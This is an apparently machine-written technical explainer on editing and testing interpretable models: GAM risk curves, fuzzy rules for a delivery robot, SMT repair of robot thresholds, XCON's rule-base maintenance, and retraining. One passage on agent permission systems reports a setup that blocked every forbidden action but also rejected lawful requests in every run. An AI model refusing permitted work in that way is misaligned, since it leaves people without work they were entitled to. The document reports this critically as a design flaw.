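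Setting both scores to zero would work in all four models, but only because inhalers have no effect of their own in the example. In real data, inhaler use might also indicate severe lung disease, and deleting its curve would discard that information. Deleting the asthma input and retraining would be no better, since the model could assign the full −0.6 to the inhaler. The developers of InterpretML, a widely used library for these models, report a similar problem in *Monotone models* on GitHub. When they forced curves to keep rising during training, the models tended to bypass the constraint through correlated inputs. The developers suggest that changing the curve after training might work better.

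Hegselmann and colleagues found one fault that affected five curves in their model. Each curve used a different summary of the same blood-clotting test, such as the highest result in the last day or the lowest in the last week. The hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so what the model had learned from older results no longer applied. The team removed all five curves. They were easy to find because they shared the test's name, but a curve for a drug that affects clotting would have been easier to miss.

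### What the safeguards catch

After every edit, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the edited range, or for one category such as women. It also lists the inputs whose values are most unusual among the affected patients. For the edit to ages over 100, this list showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The tool saves each version of the model with a timestamp and a note on the reason for the change. Users can undo any edit and must review and confirm all edits before saving the model.

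These features make slips easy to notice and reverse, but they can't show that an edit is medically right. The accuracy figures come from records with the same treatment effects as the training data, and the saved notes may contain bad reasons for an edit. In the inhaler example, inhalers would probably be near the top of the list, but the doctor would still have to open that curve and decide how much of it to remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards can't guarantee that users won't overfit the model, add harmful bias or manipulate its predictions.

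### Whether expert edits help

Hegselmann's team spent four hours reviewing 85 curves and removed 18. The model's AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680, but removing the five paired terms could account for the whole gain, because the model had scored 0.681 before the researchers added them. On the measure the team considered most important, which suits rare outcomes better than AUC does, the reviewed model scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the version without paired terms. These differences are small relative to the variation between test runs.

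The team also struggled to decide which curves to remove, and its members tended to invent explanations for odd shapes without clear evidence. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have made different choices.

More recent work has tested edits on new cases. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo asked 21 health professionals and students to edit rules in a system that rates the arm movements of stroke patients. The rules adjust the output of a fixed neural network. Before committing an edit, participants saw a forecast of its effect on performance. In one condition, they also saw a map of how cases would move relative to similar ones.

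| Preview | Change for the patient whose rules they edited | Change when applied across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | +11.5 points | +2.4 points |
| Forecast and map | +36.4 points | −5.1 points |

The richer preview led to edits that were much better for the patient in question but worse for everybody else. Someone who checked the edits only on that patient would have chosen the wrong preview for a system that applies its rules to all patients.

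Outside medicine, *IDEA* (2026) tested edits to a system that turns a language model's judgements into a formula with a weight for each factor. Experts reviewed 100 of the system's errors and removed irrelevant factors or added missing ones. Their edits corrected 38 of the errors, while giving a language model equivalent advice in words corrected 12. The test included only cases the system had got wrong, so it couldn't show whether the edits would cause errors in cases it had got right.

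None of these studies measured whether patients did better when doctors used an edited model. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt their sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. The asthma score lacks evidence on how patients would fare without prompt intensive care. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical.

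## Testing what the repair reaches and what it breaks

When a doctor raises one step of a risk curve, the score of every patient on that step rises by the same amount, but editing a fuzzy rule changes outputs by different amounts because the rule's share varies from input to input. The delivery robot's operators can calculate these amounts in advance, so they can learn a good deal about a repair before testing it.

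### How far one edit carries

To move the output by e at the reported input x, the operators change the conclusion of rule k by e / shareₖ(x), as before. At another input x′, that change counts in proportion to the rule's share there, so the edit moves the output by

shift at x′ = e × shareₖ(x′) / shareₖ(x)

This is exact for any model that averages its rules' constant conclusions, weighted by share, whatever the shape of its fuzzy sets. The table shows it for the edit that lowered the far-poor rule's conclusion from 2.0 to 0.83, where e is −0.56 and the rule's share in the reported case is 0.48.

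| Input | Share of far-poor | Shift as a multiple of e | Limit before (m/s) | Limit after (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 6, v = 2 (reported) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| d = 6, v = 3 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| d = 9.6, v = 5 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| d = 10, v = 0 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| d = 10, v = 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If 1.0 is also the safe limit at d = 6, v = 3, the repair still leaves the robot too fast there, even though visibility differs from the reported case by only one point. At d = 10, v = 0, the edit cuts the speed by more than twice as much as in the reported case. A limit of 0.83 may be needlessly slow when the nearest obstacle is 10 metres away.

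At d = 9.6, v = 5, the robot loses exactly as much speed as in the reported case, even though the obstacle is much farther away and visibility is moderate. The formula depends only on how strongly each input satisfies the rule's condition, not on whether the two situations share what made the output harmful.

The shift is greatest where the edited rule acts alone. There it equals e divided by the rule's share in the reported case, which is about twice e for far-poor and would be more than eight times e for far-good, whose share is only 0.12. Editing a rule that contributed little to the fault therefore does the most damage elsewhere.

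If the operators change several conclusions, the shifts add up. For the edit that spreads the change in proportion to the shares, the formula becomes

shift at x′ = e × Σ shareᵢ(x) × shareᵢ(x′) / Σ shareᵢ(x)²

A repair at one input now also changes the output at the other, through every rule that is active at both. This edit gives the near-poor rule an impossible conclusion. Even ignoring that, it lowers the limit at d = 10, v = 0 only to 1.24, and it also lowers the limit on a clear day with an open path by 0.19.

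An edit to a crisp rule applies fully inside the rule's boundary and not at all outside it. Suppose "far" meant more than 5 metres and "poor" meant visibility below 5, with the same four conclusions as before. Lowering far-poor from 2.0 to 1.0 would then set the speed limit to 1.0 at both d = 6, v = 3 and d = 10, v = 0, but leave it at 3.0 at d = 6, v = 5.1. Testers could tell whether the edit affects a case by checking which side of the boundary it falls on, but the jump in speed at that boundary would double from 1.0 to 2.0.

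In a model that chains several rule bases, the formula holds within each rule base but not across the whole chain. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) uses 411 rules to predict how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails. The lowest rules estimate the health of the engine's parts. A fixed curve converts each estimate into a damage score from 0 to 1, and the model keeps the higher of the two scores for each part. An edit to one of the lowest rules shifts a health estimate as the formula predicts. But the curve is flat at both ends, and the part's other score may be higher, so the predicted lifetime may not change, and testers have to run the whole model to see whether it does.

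No such formula exists when a language model applies the rules, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of edited policies.

### Corrections tested in new situations

The formula gives the size of each shift, but not how many faulty cases a repair will correct. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) measured this for programs that switch a robot from one controller to another. For example, a soccer robot switches from approaching the ball to kicking it when the ball is close enough, the aim is accurate enough and a few other conditions hold. Each condition has a threshold, and the complete program has about a dozen thresholds.

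To repair the program, a person finds moments in a recording when the robot did the wrong thing and marks what it should have done. An SMT solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for small changes to the thresholds that satisfy as many of these corrections as possible. In the paper's worked example, raising one distance threshold from 80 to 80.5 is enough.

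The researchers compared these repairs with the work of an expert who had 30 minutes to adjust the thresholds by hand, with full access to the code and a simulator. They tested both on thousands of simulated scenarios.

| Task | Corrections used | Test scenarios | Success before | Success after expert's tuning | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at goal | 2 | 57,600 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
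| Deflecting a pass | 3 | 16,776 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 3 | 5,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtaking slower cars | 2 | 17,296 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Two or three corrections had such a wide effect because a threshold applies in every scenario. The programs were also sound apart from their thresholds, and the researchers started from settings that worked badly, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The results are good evidence that a few corrections can improve behavior across many scenarios when one wrong number causes most of the failures. They are weaker evidence about repairing a fault that occurs only in unusual situations.

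The choice of corrections matters too. In another test, Holtz and colleagues drew corrections at random for a robot that succeeded about 30% of the time. The effect of a single correction ranged from almost nothing to a very large improvement. On average, the success rate kept rising up to about 25 corrections.

A local patch lets people choose where a repair applies. In *Patch Learning*, Wu and Mendel (2019) add such patches to fuzzy models that fit their data badly. They divide the inputs into regions according to which rules are active, find the region with the largest total error and train a separate model for it. The new model replaces the original inside that region only.

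In the simplest fuzzy example, which has one input, a patch covering values from 0 to 2.11 cut the typical error in that range from 2.41 to 0.11. The patch has no effect outside its region. But the method's last step retrains the original model on the remaining data, which can change any output outside the patches. Retraining can also account for much of the reduction in error. In an example without fuzzy rules, two patches reduced the typical error from 2.56 to 1.33, and retraining then reduced it to 0.03. Skipping this step keeps the repair contained but loses the further reduction in error.

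Wu and Mendel warn that jumps at the edge of a patch can make a control system unstable. If the robot's operators used a patch to set the speed limit to 1.0 only for distances from 5 to 7 metres and visibility below 3, the robot would speed up as it came within 5 metres of an obstacle. The same would happen after an edit to one of 121 narrow rules.

Their method for finding regions also fails with bell-shaped fuzzy sets, because every rule is then active everywhere, so the whole input range forms a single region. The robot's four-rule model has the same problem.

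Patches can also fade out gradually. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) patch a learned model that scores how acceptable a proposed action is, without changing the system that proposes the actions. In their test, the model should have rewarded only the points in a cube that were near an expert's path, but it also rewarded many points far from it. On a grid of 8,000 points, 4,927 had rewards to remove and 783 had rewards to keep.

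Each patch lowers the reward by an amount that follows a bell curve, with the largest reduction at the patch's centre. A planning program starts with the flaws farthest from the path and gives them the widest patches. Before it adds a patch, it calculates which neighbouring flaws the patch will also remove and how much reward the points near the path will lose. If any of these points would lose more than 0.10 in that round of patching, the program narrows or rejects the patch.

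The patches removed all 4,927 unwanted rewards, and all 783 points near the path kept their rewards. In a similar test, narrow patches of a fixed width also preserved the 783 points, but each patch corrected so few flaws that 1,500 of them weren't enough to remove them all.

The pass mark for the 783 points was low, because a point counted as preserved if its reward stayed above 0.005, even if the reward had lost most of its value. The counts also cover only the grid points, which are about 0.1 apart. The planner's narrowest patches fade to a quarter of their strength or less halfway to the next point, so an unwanted reward could survive between two points that both pass. Malomgré and Simoens say that their check guarantees nothing about points they didn't sample.

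*AIR* (2026) reports that written rules restricting AI agents can prevent incidents beyond the task that prompted them. After an incident, the system writes a rule to block similar plans, and these rules also prevented related incidents in other tasks. But the researchers ran the same tasks in three rounds, so some of the incidents prevented in later rounds may have been repeats of the ones that prompted the rules.

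### Testing the robot's repair

Suppose the operators require the limit to be at most 1.0 wherever the obstacle is within 6 metres and visibility is 3 or less. They also allow limits they have already accepted elsewhere to change by at most 0.2. They can then test the far-poor edit in three steps.

**Target cases.** The robot's limit rises with both distance and visibility, so it is highest in the region at d = 6, v = 3. If that case passes, the whole region passes. The repair fails there because the limit is 1.15. Lowering far-poor further to 0.5, the lowest value that keeps the rules in order, would still leave the limit slightly too high at 1.01, so the operators would also have to change another number.

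Few trained models are this simple, and testers usually have to sample the region, though a solver can sometimes check all of it. Henry and colleagues point out that a model with triangular fuzzy sets and constant conclusions translates exactly into conditions that a solver can check for every input. They ran no solver on their own model, but they cite earlier work in which Arnett and colleagues proved properties of fuzzy controllers this way. A proof covers only the property and region specified for it. If the fault extends to visibility 4, neither the proof nor the target cases will reveal it.

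**Neighbours along each input.** The operators should then change one input at a time, starting from the reported case.

| Input | Limit before (m/s) | Limit after (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 6, v = 1 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| d = 6, v = 2 (reported) | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| d = 6, v = 4 | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| d = 4, v = 2 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| d = 8, v = 2 | 1.88 | 1.13 |

Testing inputs near the reported case reveals changes that the case alone can't. At 6 metres, each point of visibility used to add 0.08 to the limit and now adds 0.15. An unsteady visibility reading will therefore make the robot's speed vary almost twice as much. At visibility 2, each metre of distance used to add 0.16 and now adds 0.07, so the robot slows down less as it approaches an obstacle.

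Changing one input at a time misses combinations of changes. Neither line of neighbours passes through d = 10, v = 0, where the edit has its greatest effect. The operators should always add the input where the edited rule has its highest share to the test set.

Shares also help with choosing control cases. The useful ones are inputs where far-poor has a large share and the operators were happy with the old limit. The clear day at d = 10, v = 10 is a poor choice for this edit because far-poor has no share there. It can reveal an edit to the wrong rule, but not a side effect of the right edit.

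The edit changes the limit by more than 0.2 across about half of the input range outside the target region, so there are plenty of inputs to choose from. These changes are side effects only where the old limit was right. How often the robot meets such inputs also matters, but the operators can't work that out from the formula.

Control cases can improve a repair as well as test it. Holtz and colleagues worked on a soccer robot that often kicked too early and succeeded 78.5% of the time. They gave the solver a series of corrections that delayed one early kick. Success rose in some parts of the field and fell in others, leaving the overall rate at 78.3%. When they added 20 already correct kicks as examples to preserve, the rate rose to 82.6%. Specifying which part of the condition the solver should change worked almost as well, at 82.4%. But cases used to make a repair can't also test it independently,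 so testers need to hold others back.

Testers should count corrected and broken cases separately. Gao and colleagues' editing program undid a change to one branch of a decision tree when the overall score fell, but a change that corrects ten cases and breaks nine would pass that check. In *VEPA*, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) edit rules that allow or refuse actions by AI agents. Their program measures how well each candidate edit repairs earlier failures and how many correct decisions it breaks. It then looks for edits that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

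*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends a stricter rule for such systems. Before choosing a change, the operators should list the lawful requests that the system must keep allowing, and no improvement elsewhere can make up for losing one of them. One of the paper's setups would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of forbidden actions, because it blocked them all, but it also rejected lawful requests in every run.

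### Checking the rules against each other

If the operators add, delete or reword a rule, they also need to check that the rules are still consistent with each other. For crisp rules, Nguyen and colleagues define a conflict as two rules that give opposite decisions when at least one possible action satisfies both conditions. A program can check every pair of rules for such conflicts.

That definition doesn't suit fuzzy rules, which normally overlap and have different conclusions. A real contradiction would be two rules with the same condition and incompatible conclusions, such as two far-poor rules with limits of 0.5 and 3.0. The model would average them without any sign of a problem.

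*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) looks for errors like this using a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram of how rules feed into one another. Each statement in the rules, such as "the risk is high", becomes a circle called a place. Each rule becomes a bar called a transition, with arrows leading in from its conditions and out to its conclusion. A token in a place means the statement holds to a degree from 0 to 1. When every place with an arrow into a bar has a token, the rule fires and puts a token in the place for its conclusion.

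A program follows the tokens from the starting facts and records each combination that can arise. People can then search the resulting reachability graph for four kinds of error.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing rule | A rule needs a fact that no input or other rule supplies |
| Contradiction | The same facts lead to a conclusion by one route and to its opposite by another |
| Circularity | A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A |
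| Redundancy | One rule concludes B from A, and another concludes B from A and C |

A redundant rule changes the output of a model that averages its rules' outputs, although it would change no conclusion in ordinary logic. If somebody accidentally entered the original far-poor rule twice, its total share of the average would grow, and the limit at d = 6, v = 2 would rise from 1.56 to 1.70. Deleting a redundant rule can also change outputs, so the operators should test that edit like any other.

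Dyoub and Lisi applied the method to their care robot. They split its six rules into twelve simpler ones and found no structural errors, even though the rules left out the long-term consequences of refusing medicine. After adding those consequences as an input, along with a rule that used it, they tested two outputs that domain experts expected to exceed 0.7. One was 0.72 and passed, but the other was 0.64 and failed, although the rules were structurally sound.

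Structural checks are even less useful for an edit that changes only a number. The delivery robot's Petri net is the same whether the far-poor rule's conclusion is 2.0, 0.83 or 50, so all three values would pass.

People also have to decide what to do about any error the graph reveals. In *Fuzzy Petri Nets for Human Behavior Verification and Validation* (2013), the researchers found a possible inconsistency and consulted students, who served as the experts, before removing one of the rules. Removing a rule is another edit, so the target and control cases need to be run again.

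Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can pass all their structural checks and still fail on future cases. Their system therefore lets a new rule affect decisions only after enough evidence supports it, and withdraws the rule if later feedback contradicts it.

### Testing behaviour over time

Target, neighbour and control cases all test the output for a fixed input. In a controller, each output also affects the next input, so a repair can pass these tests and still leave the behaviour almost unchanged. Holtz and colleagues first tried to repair the early kicks with a single correction, which ruled out kicking at the moment the robot had kicked. The solver satisfied the correction, but the robot kicked one time step later instead, and its success rate went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

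To write more useful corrections, the researchers simulated the robot continuing to approach the ball until a person picked the right moment to kick. This gave them 26 moments when the robot should not kick and one when it should. These corrections worked well only when combined with examples to preserve or a restriction on what the solver could change.

A repair can also have side effects that don't show up in any single output. Suppose the delivery robot always drives at its speed limit and visibility is 2. Before the far-poor edit, it took 6.6 seconds to go from 10 metres to 1 metre from an obstacle. After the edit, it takes 9.6 seconds. Each speed limit along the way is safer with respect to the obstacle ahead, but a robot crossing a road now spends 45% longer in traffic.

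To reveal this, the operators need to run the old and new rules in a simulator from the same starting points and compare collisions, journey times and sudden changes of speed. Feeding old recordings through the edited rules won't reveal it, because the recordings contain only situations that the old rules led to. The simulator runs should include some in which visibility changes during the journey, since the edited robot reacts more strongly to visibility.

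A simulator can still leave out whatever causes trouble in the real world. Holtz and colleagues adjusted a soccer robot's thresholds until it performed well in simulation, but on a real field it scored in only about a quarter of 90 trials. Three corrections raised its success rate to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%, better than a more elaborate program that had played in RoboCup 2017. The first corrections came from recordings of trials with the same 18 starting positions for the ball, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how the robot would do from other positions.

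## Making repeated repairs, and faults that editing cannot fix

A repair often leads to a new complaint. Lowering far-poor to 0.83 brought the delivery robot's limit at d = 6, v = 2 down to 1.0 metres per second, but it also lowered the limit at d = 9, v = 1 from 1.95 to 1.00. Suppose the operators find that needlessly slow for an obstacle 9 metres away and want a limit of at least 1.8.

If the operators correct the new case by raising far-poor's conclusion to 1.82, the limit in the first case rises back to 1.47. Correcting the first case again returns far-poor's conclusion to 0.83. The operators could alternate between 0.83 and 1.82 forever, and every edit would pass a test on the case that prompted it.

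### Solving for several corrections together

To escape the loop, the operators can write each correction as an equation. The shares are known and the conclusions are the unknowns. With c₁ for near-poor, c₂ for near-good, c₃ for far-poor and c₄ for far-good, the two corrections are

0.32c₁ + 0.08c₂ + 0.48c₃ + 0.12c₄ = 1.0

0.09c₁ + 0.01c₂ + 0.81c₃ + 0.09c₄ = 1.8

The two equations in four unknowns have infinitely many solutions, but comparing the shares in the two cases proves that every solution includes a negative speed, which is impossible. For example, if the operators leave near-good at 1.0 and far-good at 3.0, far-poor has to be 2.02 and near-poor has to be −1.28.

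| Condition | Share at d = 6, v = 2 | Share at d = 9, v = 1 | Second share divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| near and poor | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| near and good | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| far and poor | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.6875 |
| far and good | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

A rule contributes its share times its conclusion, so going from the first case to the second multiplies each contribution by the figure in the last column. The largest of these figures is 0.81/0.48 = 1.6875. If no conclusion is negative, the second limit is at most 1.6875 times the first, so it cannot reach 1.8 when the first is 1.0 or less.

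The operators could reach that bound only by setting every conclusion except far-poor to zero, which would make the robot stand still on a clear day. If they also require that the robot never goes faster in worse visibility or closer to an obstacle, the bound is tighter, because far-good must be at least as high as far-poor. They then get the largest ratio between the two speed limits by making the two "far" conclusions equal and the two "near" conclusions zero. The "far" rules together have a share of 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so the second limit can be at most 1.5 times the first.

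Corrections can also conflict when the conclusions are free to take any value. At a fixed visibility, the robot's limit changes linearly with distance, so if the operators specify limits at 4, 6 and 8 metres, the limit at 6 metres has to be the average of the other two. The model has only four conclusions, so four independent corrections determine all of them, and a fifth will usually conflict with the rest.

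Least squares still produces an answer when equations conflict, but that answer may miss every target by a little, so it is a poor way to enforce a safety limit. The operators would do better to state the limit as a condition that every solution must meet, and then check whether a solution exists. If they use a solver that satisfies as many corrections as it can, like the one Holtz and colleagues used for their soccer robot, they should check which corrections it left unsatisfied.

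### Adding a word for middle distances

The conflict arises because the same two "far" rules dominate at both 6 and 9 metres. A new term, "middle", can separate the two distances. It could rise from 0 at d = 0 to 1 at d = 6 and fall back to 0 at d = 10, with "near" now falling to 0 at 6 metres and "far" beginning there. The model then needs two more rules, middle-poor and middle-good. If their conclusions are 1.4 and 2.2, the six rules give exactly the same limits as the original four, so the operators can add the term without changing the robot's behaviour and make the repair afterwards.

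Lowering middle-poor from 1.4 to 0.7 reduces the limit at d = 6, v = 2 to 1.0. The limit at d = 9, v = 1 is then 1.79, and raising far-poor from 2.0 to 2.02 brings it to 1.80. The second edit doesn't change the limit at 6 metres, because that distance no longer counts as far at all. All the conclusions stay positive and in order.

The repair has drawbacks besides the extra rules. At visibility 2, the speed limit used to fall from 2.2 to 1.56 between 10 and 6 metres from an obstacle. Now it falls from 2.2 to 1.0, so the robot has to slow down almost twice as sharply. The meaning of "far" has also changed, so anyone who remembers the old rules may misread the new ones.

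### How a full grid grows

The robot has a rule for every combination of its terms. A model like this with n inputs and m terms per input has mⁿ rules.

| Inputs | 2 terms each | 3 terms each | 5 terms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

A person can read 27 rules with three-part conditions, but nobody can keep 3,125 rules in mind, even if each is a plain sentence.

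Editing also gets harder, because the output is divided among more rules. In a model with five inputs and two terms for each, each of the 32 rules has a 1/32 share of the output at the middle of the input range. To lower a speed limit there by 0.56 metres per second through one rule, the operators would have to lower that rule's conclusion by about 18 metres per second. In practice they would have to change many rules at once and review the effects of every change.

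Hostetter and Chi recommend using as few terms and rules as the task allows. Their training program adds a term only when no existing term describes an input well enough. It also delays adding terms so that there is time during training to determine which rules should use each one. They also propose calculating the shares in a way that sets negligible ones to exactly zero. In their illustration, a model with 2,056 rules might then use only three for a given input. This makes a single trace short enough to read, but an editor still has to find out which other inputs use the same three rules.

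### XCON and the cost of special cases

Crisp rule bases don't need a rule for every combination, but they can still become unmanageably large as people add special cases. The best-documented example is XCON, originally called R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its VAX computers. Given a customer's order, XCON added missing parts and worked out where each part should go.

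The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. In *The Formative Years*, its developer, McDermott, recalls guessing that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Experts looked at its mistakes, and each discussion led to several new rules, some for the mistake itself and others for related situations it brought to mind. By September it had 750 rules, and special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

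| Date | Rules | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Program rewritten |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features and repairs added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | More computers and options covered |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The 1984 figure comes from *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, who thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. The last row is from Soloway et al. (1987), *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

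These numbers include changes to XCON that didn't correct faults. Of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The rest provided new features, such as planning the layout of a computer room. Much of the later change was needed because DEC's products changed. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues cite DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. They saw similar rates for some of AT&T's telephone equipment.

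XCON is better evidence of how hard it becomes to edit a large rule base. Configuring a typical order took about 1,000 steps, and each rule that fired could change the facts that later rules tested, so the firing sequence mattered. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, reports that programmers had used various tricks over the years to force the right sequence. Some rules also served several situations, and someone changing one couldn't be sure of its original purpose.

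When two rules applied in XCON's programming language and one matched everything the other did and more, the more specific rule took precedence. A programmer could therefore add an exception without changing the general rule. But nobody can tell from the general rule alone when it will take effect. Ripple-down rules handle this better because they attach each exception to the rule it corrects.

Fuzzy models usually have no such preference for the specific rule, so adding a special case may have little effect. Dyoub and Lisi had this problem when they added long-term consequences to their care robot's inputs. One new rule, with a certainty of 0.72, has the robot try again later if the risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium. The old rule, with a certainty of 0.80, still has it accept the patient's refusal whenever the risk is low. Because the old rule requires only low risk,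 it always fires at least as strongly as the new one. The new rule therefore can't outweigh it on its own, and the old rule needs editing too.

### Inputs that are missing or wrong

No set of rules can correct a fault if the model receives the same numbers in the safe case and the unsafe one, as with the dry and wet floors. A model whose only inputs are distance and visibility has to give the same answer for both floors, whatever terms, rules or conclusions it uses. The operators can set a limit that is safe on a wet floor and accept a slow robot on dry days, or they can give the model a reading of the floor. A new input needs rules that use it and a sensor or a person to supply it. Adding an input took Dyoub and Lisi's care robot from 12 simple rules to 17, and somebody now has to rate the long-term consequences for every patient.

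Irregular errors in the inputs cause the same problem. If the distance sensor sometimes reads 6 metres when a glass door is 2 metres away, the robot would have to drive at 0.92 every time the sensor read 6 metres in that visibility. Rescaling the reading can correct a constant error but not an irregular one.

XCON's problem reports give a rough idea of how often the rules are to blame. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed reports on about 40% of the orders. McDermott says that the causes divided fairly evenly into five classes:

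- an incorrect description of a part in the database
- an incorrect rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as entered
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report

Only two of these are faults in the rules, so rule editing was the right response to roughly two fifths of the reports. Another two fifths came from bad data, so a team that answered every report with a new rule would have based many rules on typing errors. The proportions will be different for a robot with sensors.

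### When people disagree about the right output

Sometimes an output is wrong only by one person's standard. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders because DEC had asked for that. In July 1980, a factory manager complained about it. His factory assembled what it could from an incomplete order while staff asked the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use a plan that included the missing parts. McDermott's team changed XCON to produce a second plan without the added parts, which gave both groups what they needed.

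A care robot has to choose one action. Dyoub and Lisi wrote separate standards for a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Each standard ranks the three ethical principles, states which action is acceptable at each level of risk, and sets how closely the model's output must match the expected output on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Patient advocate | Clinician | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
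| Highest principle | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
| Lowest principle | Nonmaleficence | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Accept the refusal | Risk below 50% | Risk below 50% | Risk below 50% |
| Try again later | 50% to 80% | 50% to just under 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Try again now | Above 80% | 60% or more | Above 70% |
| Match required | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In the example, the risk is 63.1% and the robot decides to try again now. The clinician wants that action, but the decision's match with the clinician's standard is only 0.81, so it narrowly fails even that standard. The advocate and the board both want the robot to try later, and the decision's match with each of their standards is 0.49.

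Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the certainty of the rule for trying now from 0.90 to 0.95, which favours the clinician, and that of the rule for trying later from 0.70 to 0.90, which favours the other two. Whatever the certainties are, the robot will take one action, and at 63.1% no action is acceptable to all three.

The table shows that the three standards conflict only when the risk is between 60% and 80%. Outside that range, they all call for the same action, so editing can satisfy everyone. For risks within the range, someone with the authority to decide has to choose whose standard applies. The hospital could also have the robot call a nurse in those cases.

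Dyoub and Lisi's own test counts a decision as valid if it meets at least one standard, so it doesn't settle the matter. A small edit that raised the clinician's match from 0.81 to 0.85 could make the decision valid while the other two still rejected it. The test is a reasonable way to recognise that people differ, but it can approve opposite actions for the same patient.

Some disagreements are about facts, and evidence may resolve them. For a moderately ill patient in a bad mental state, the advocate's rules give a high risk of harm and the clinician's give a medium one. Records of similar patients could show which rating is more accurate, but not how much risk justifies pressing a competent adult to take her medicine.

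### When to stop editing

Several signs suggest that a model needs a redesign:

- **The corrections have no acceptable solution together.** The model needs another term or another input, and further changes to the conclusions will only move the error around.
- **Conclusions keep ending up at the edge of their permitted range.** If successive repairs push near-poor to zero, that rule is probably making up for a fault somewhere else.
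- **Editors can't explain what a rule is for.** Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, name this as a major difficulty in maintaining large rule bases.
- **Edits take longer although they are no bigger than before.** Soloway et al. found XCON increasingly difficult to change while its performance was still satisfactory, so a team that watches only the error rate will notice this late.

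A redesign can start from the existing rules. McDermott's team spent about four person-months rewriting XCON in a newer version of its language, and the number of rules fell by a third even though the program gained some abilities. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing duplicates, replacing groups of rules with general ones and simplifying the method. Another 100, which had only checked whether a goal had been reached, turned out to be unnecessary.

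McDermott didn't think the team could have written the tidier version first. Experts noticed what knowledge was missing only when they saw XCON's mistakes, so the team had to build up the rules one correction at a time before anyone could see how to organise them. He also expected XCON would need rewriting again. DEC later developed a new language, RIME, for rewriting it. According to Neumann, RIME groups rules by the subtask they serve, provides standard sequences of steps, and uses templates to stop programmers from writing rules in incompatible styles.

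AT&T designed its own configurator differently. Wright and colleagues stored facts about which products are possible, instead of rules about what to do next. For example, two kinds of circuit pack share the seven slots in one type of shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of them in total. The software detects contradictions between such statements, many of them before anyone runs the configurator, and Wright and colleagues credit this with making the product knowledge easier to maintain.

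Any redesign can bring back faults that earlier edits corrected, because it may not preserve those edits. The team should therefore keep the cases that prompted the edits, along with the control cases, and run them all on the new version.

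## Retraining or overriding the model instead

A team that redesigns a rule base usually has to train it again, and some teams retrain whenever they find a fault. Retraining balances a correction against all the other data, which a rule edit doesn't do. Retraining can also change the model's structure, for example by adding a term or a branch. A team can also leave the model unchanged and override its wrong decisions.

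### What one corrected example does

Suppose the delivery robot learned its four conclusions by least squares from 121 recorded drives, one for each pair of whole-number readings from 0 to 10. The recorded speeds match its original limits exactly. The operators want a limit of 1.0 metres per second at d = 6, v = 2, so they change the records and retrain.

| Training records | Limit at d = 6, v = 2 | Limit at d = 10, v = 0 | Limit at d = 10, v = 10 |
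|---|---|---|---|
| Original 121 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| One corrected record added | 1.55 | 1.98 | 3.00 |
| 58 copies of the corrected record added | 1.28 | 1.50 | 3.10 |
| 15 of the original records corrected | 1.48 | 1.89 | 3.03 |

Retraining with one corrected record has almost no effect, because 121 other records still match the old limits. With 58 copies of the corrected record, the robot's speed limit moves halfway to the correct value, but the robot also drives faster on a clear day with an open path. This happens because least squares keeps the total error small by raising some limits to offset lowering others.

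For the last row, the operators corrected every record that broke their requirement that the limit be at most 1.0 within 6 metres at visibility 3 or less. The limit is still 1.48, because four rules can't produce low limits in that region and keep the old limits everywhere else. Meeting the requirement takes training that can change the model's structure. A decision tree, for instance, could separate the region from the rest with one test on distance and one on visibility.

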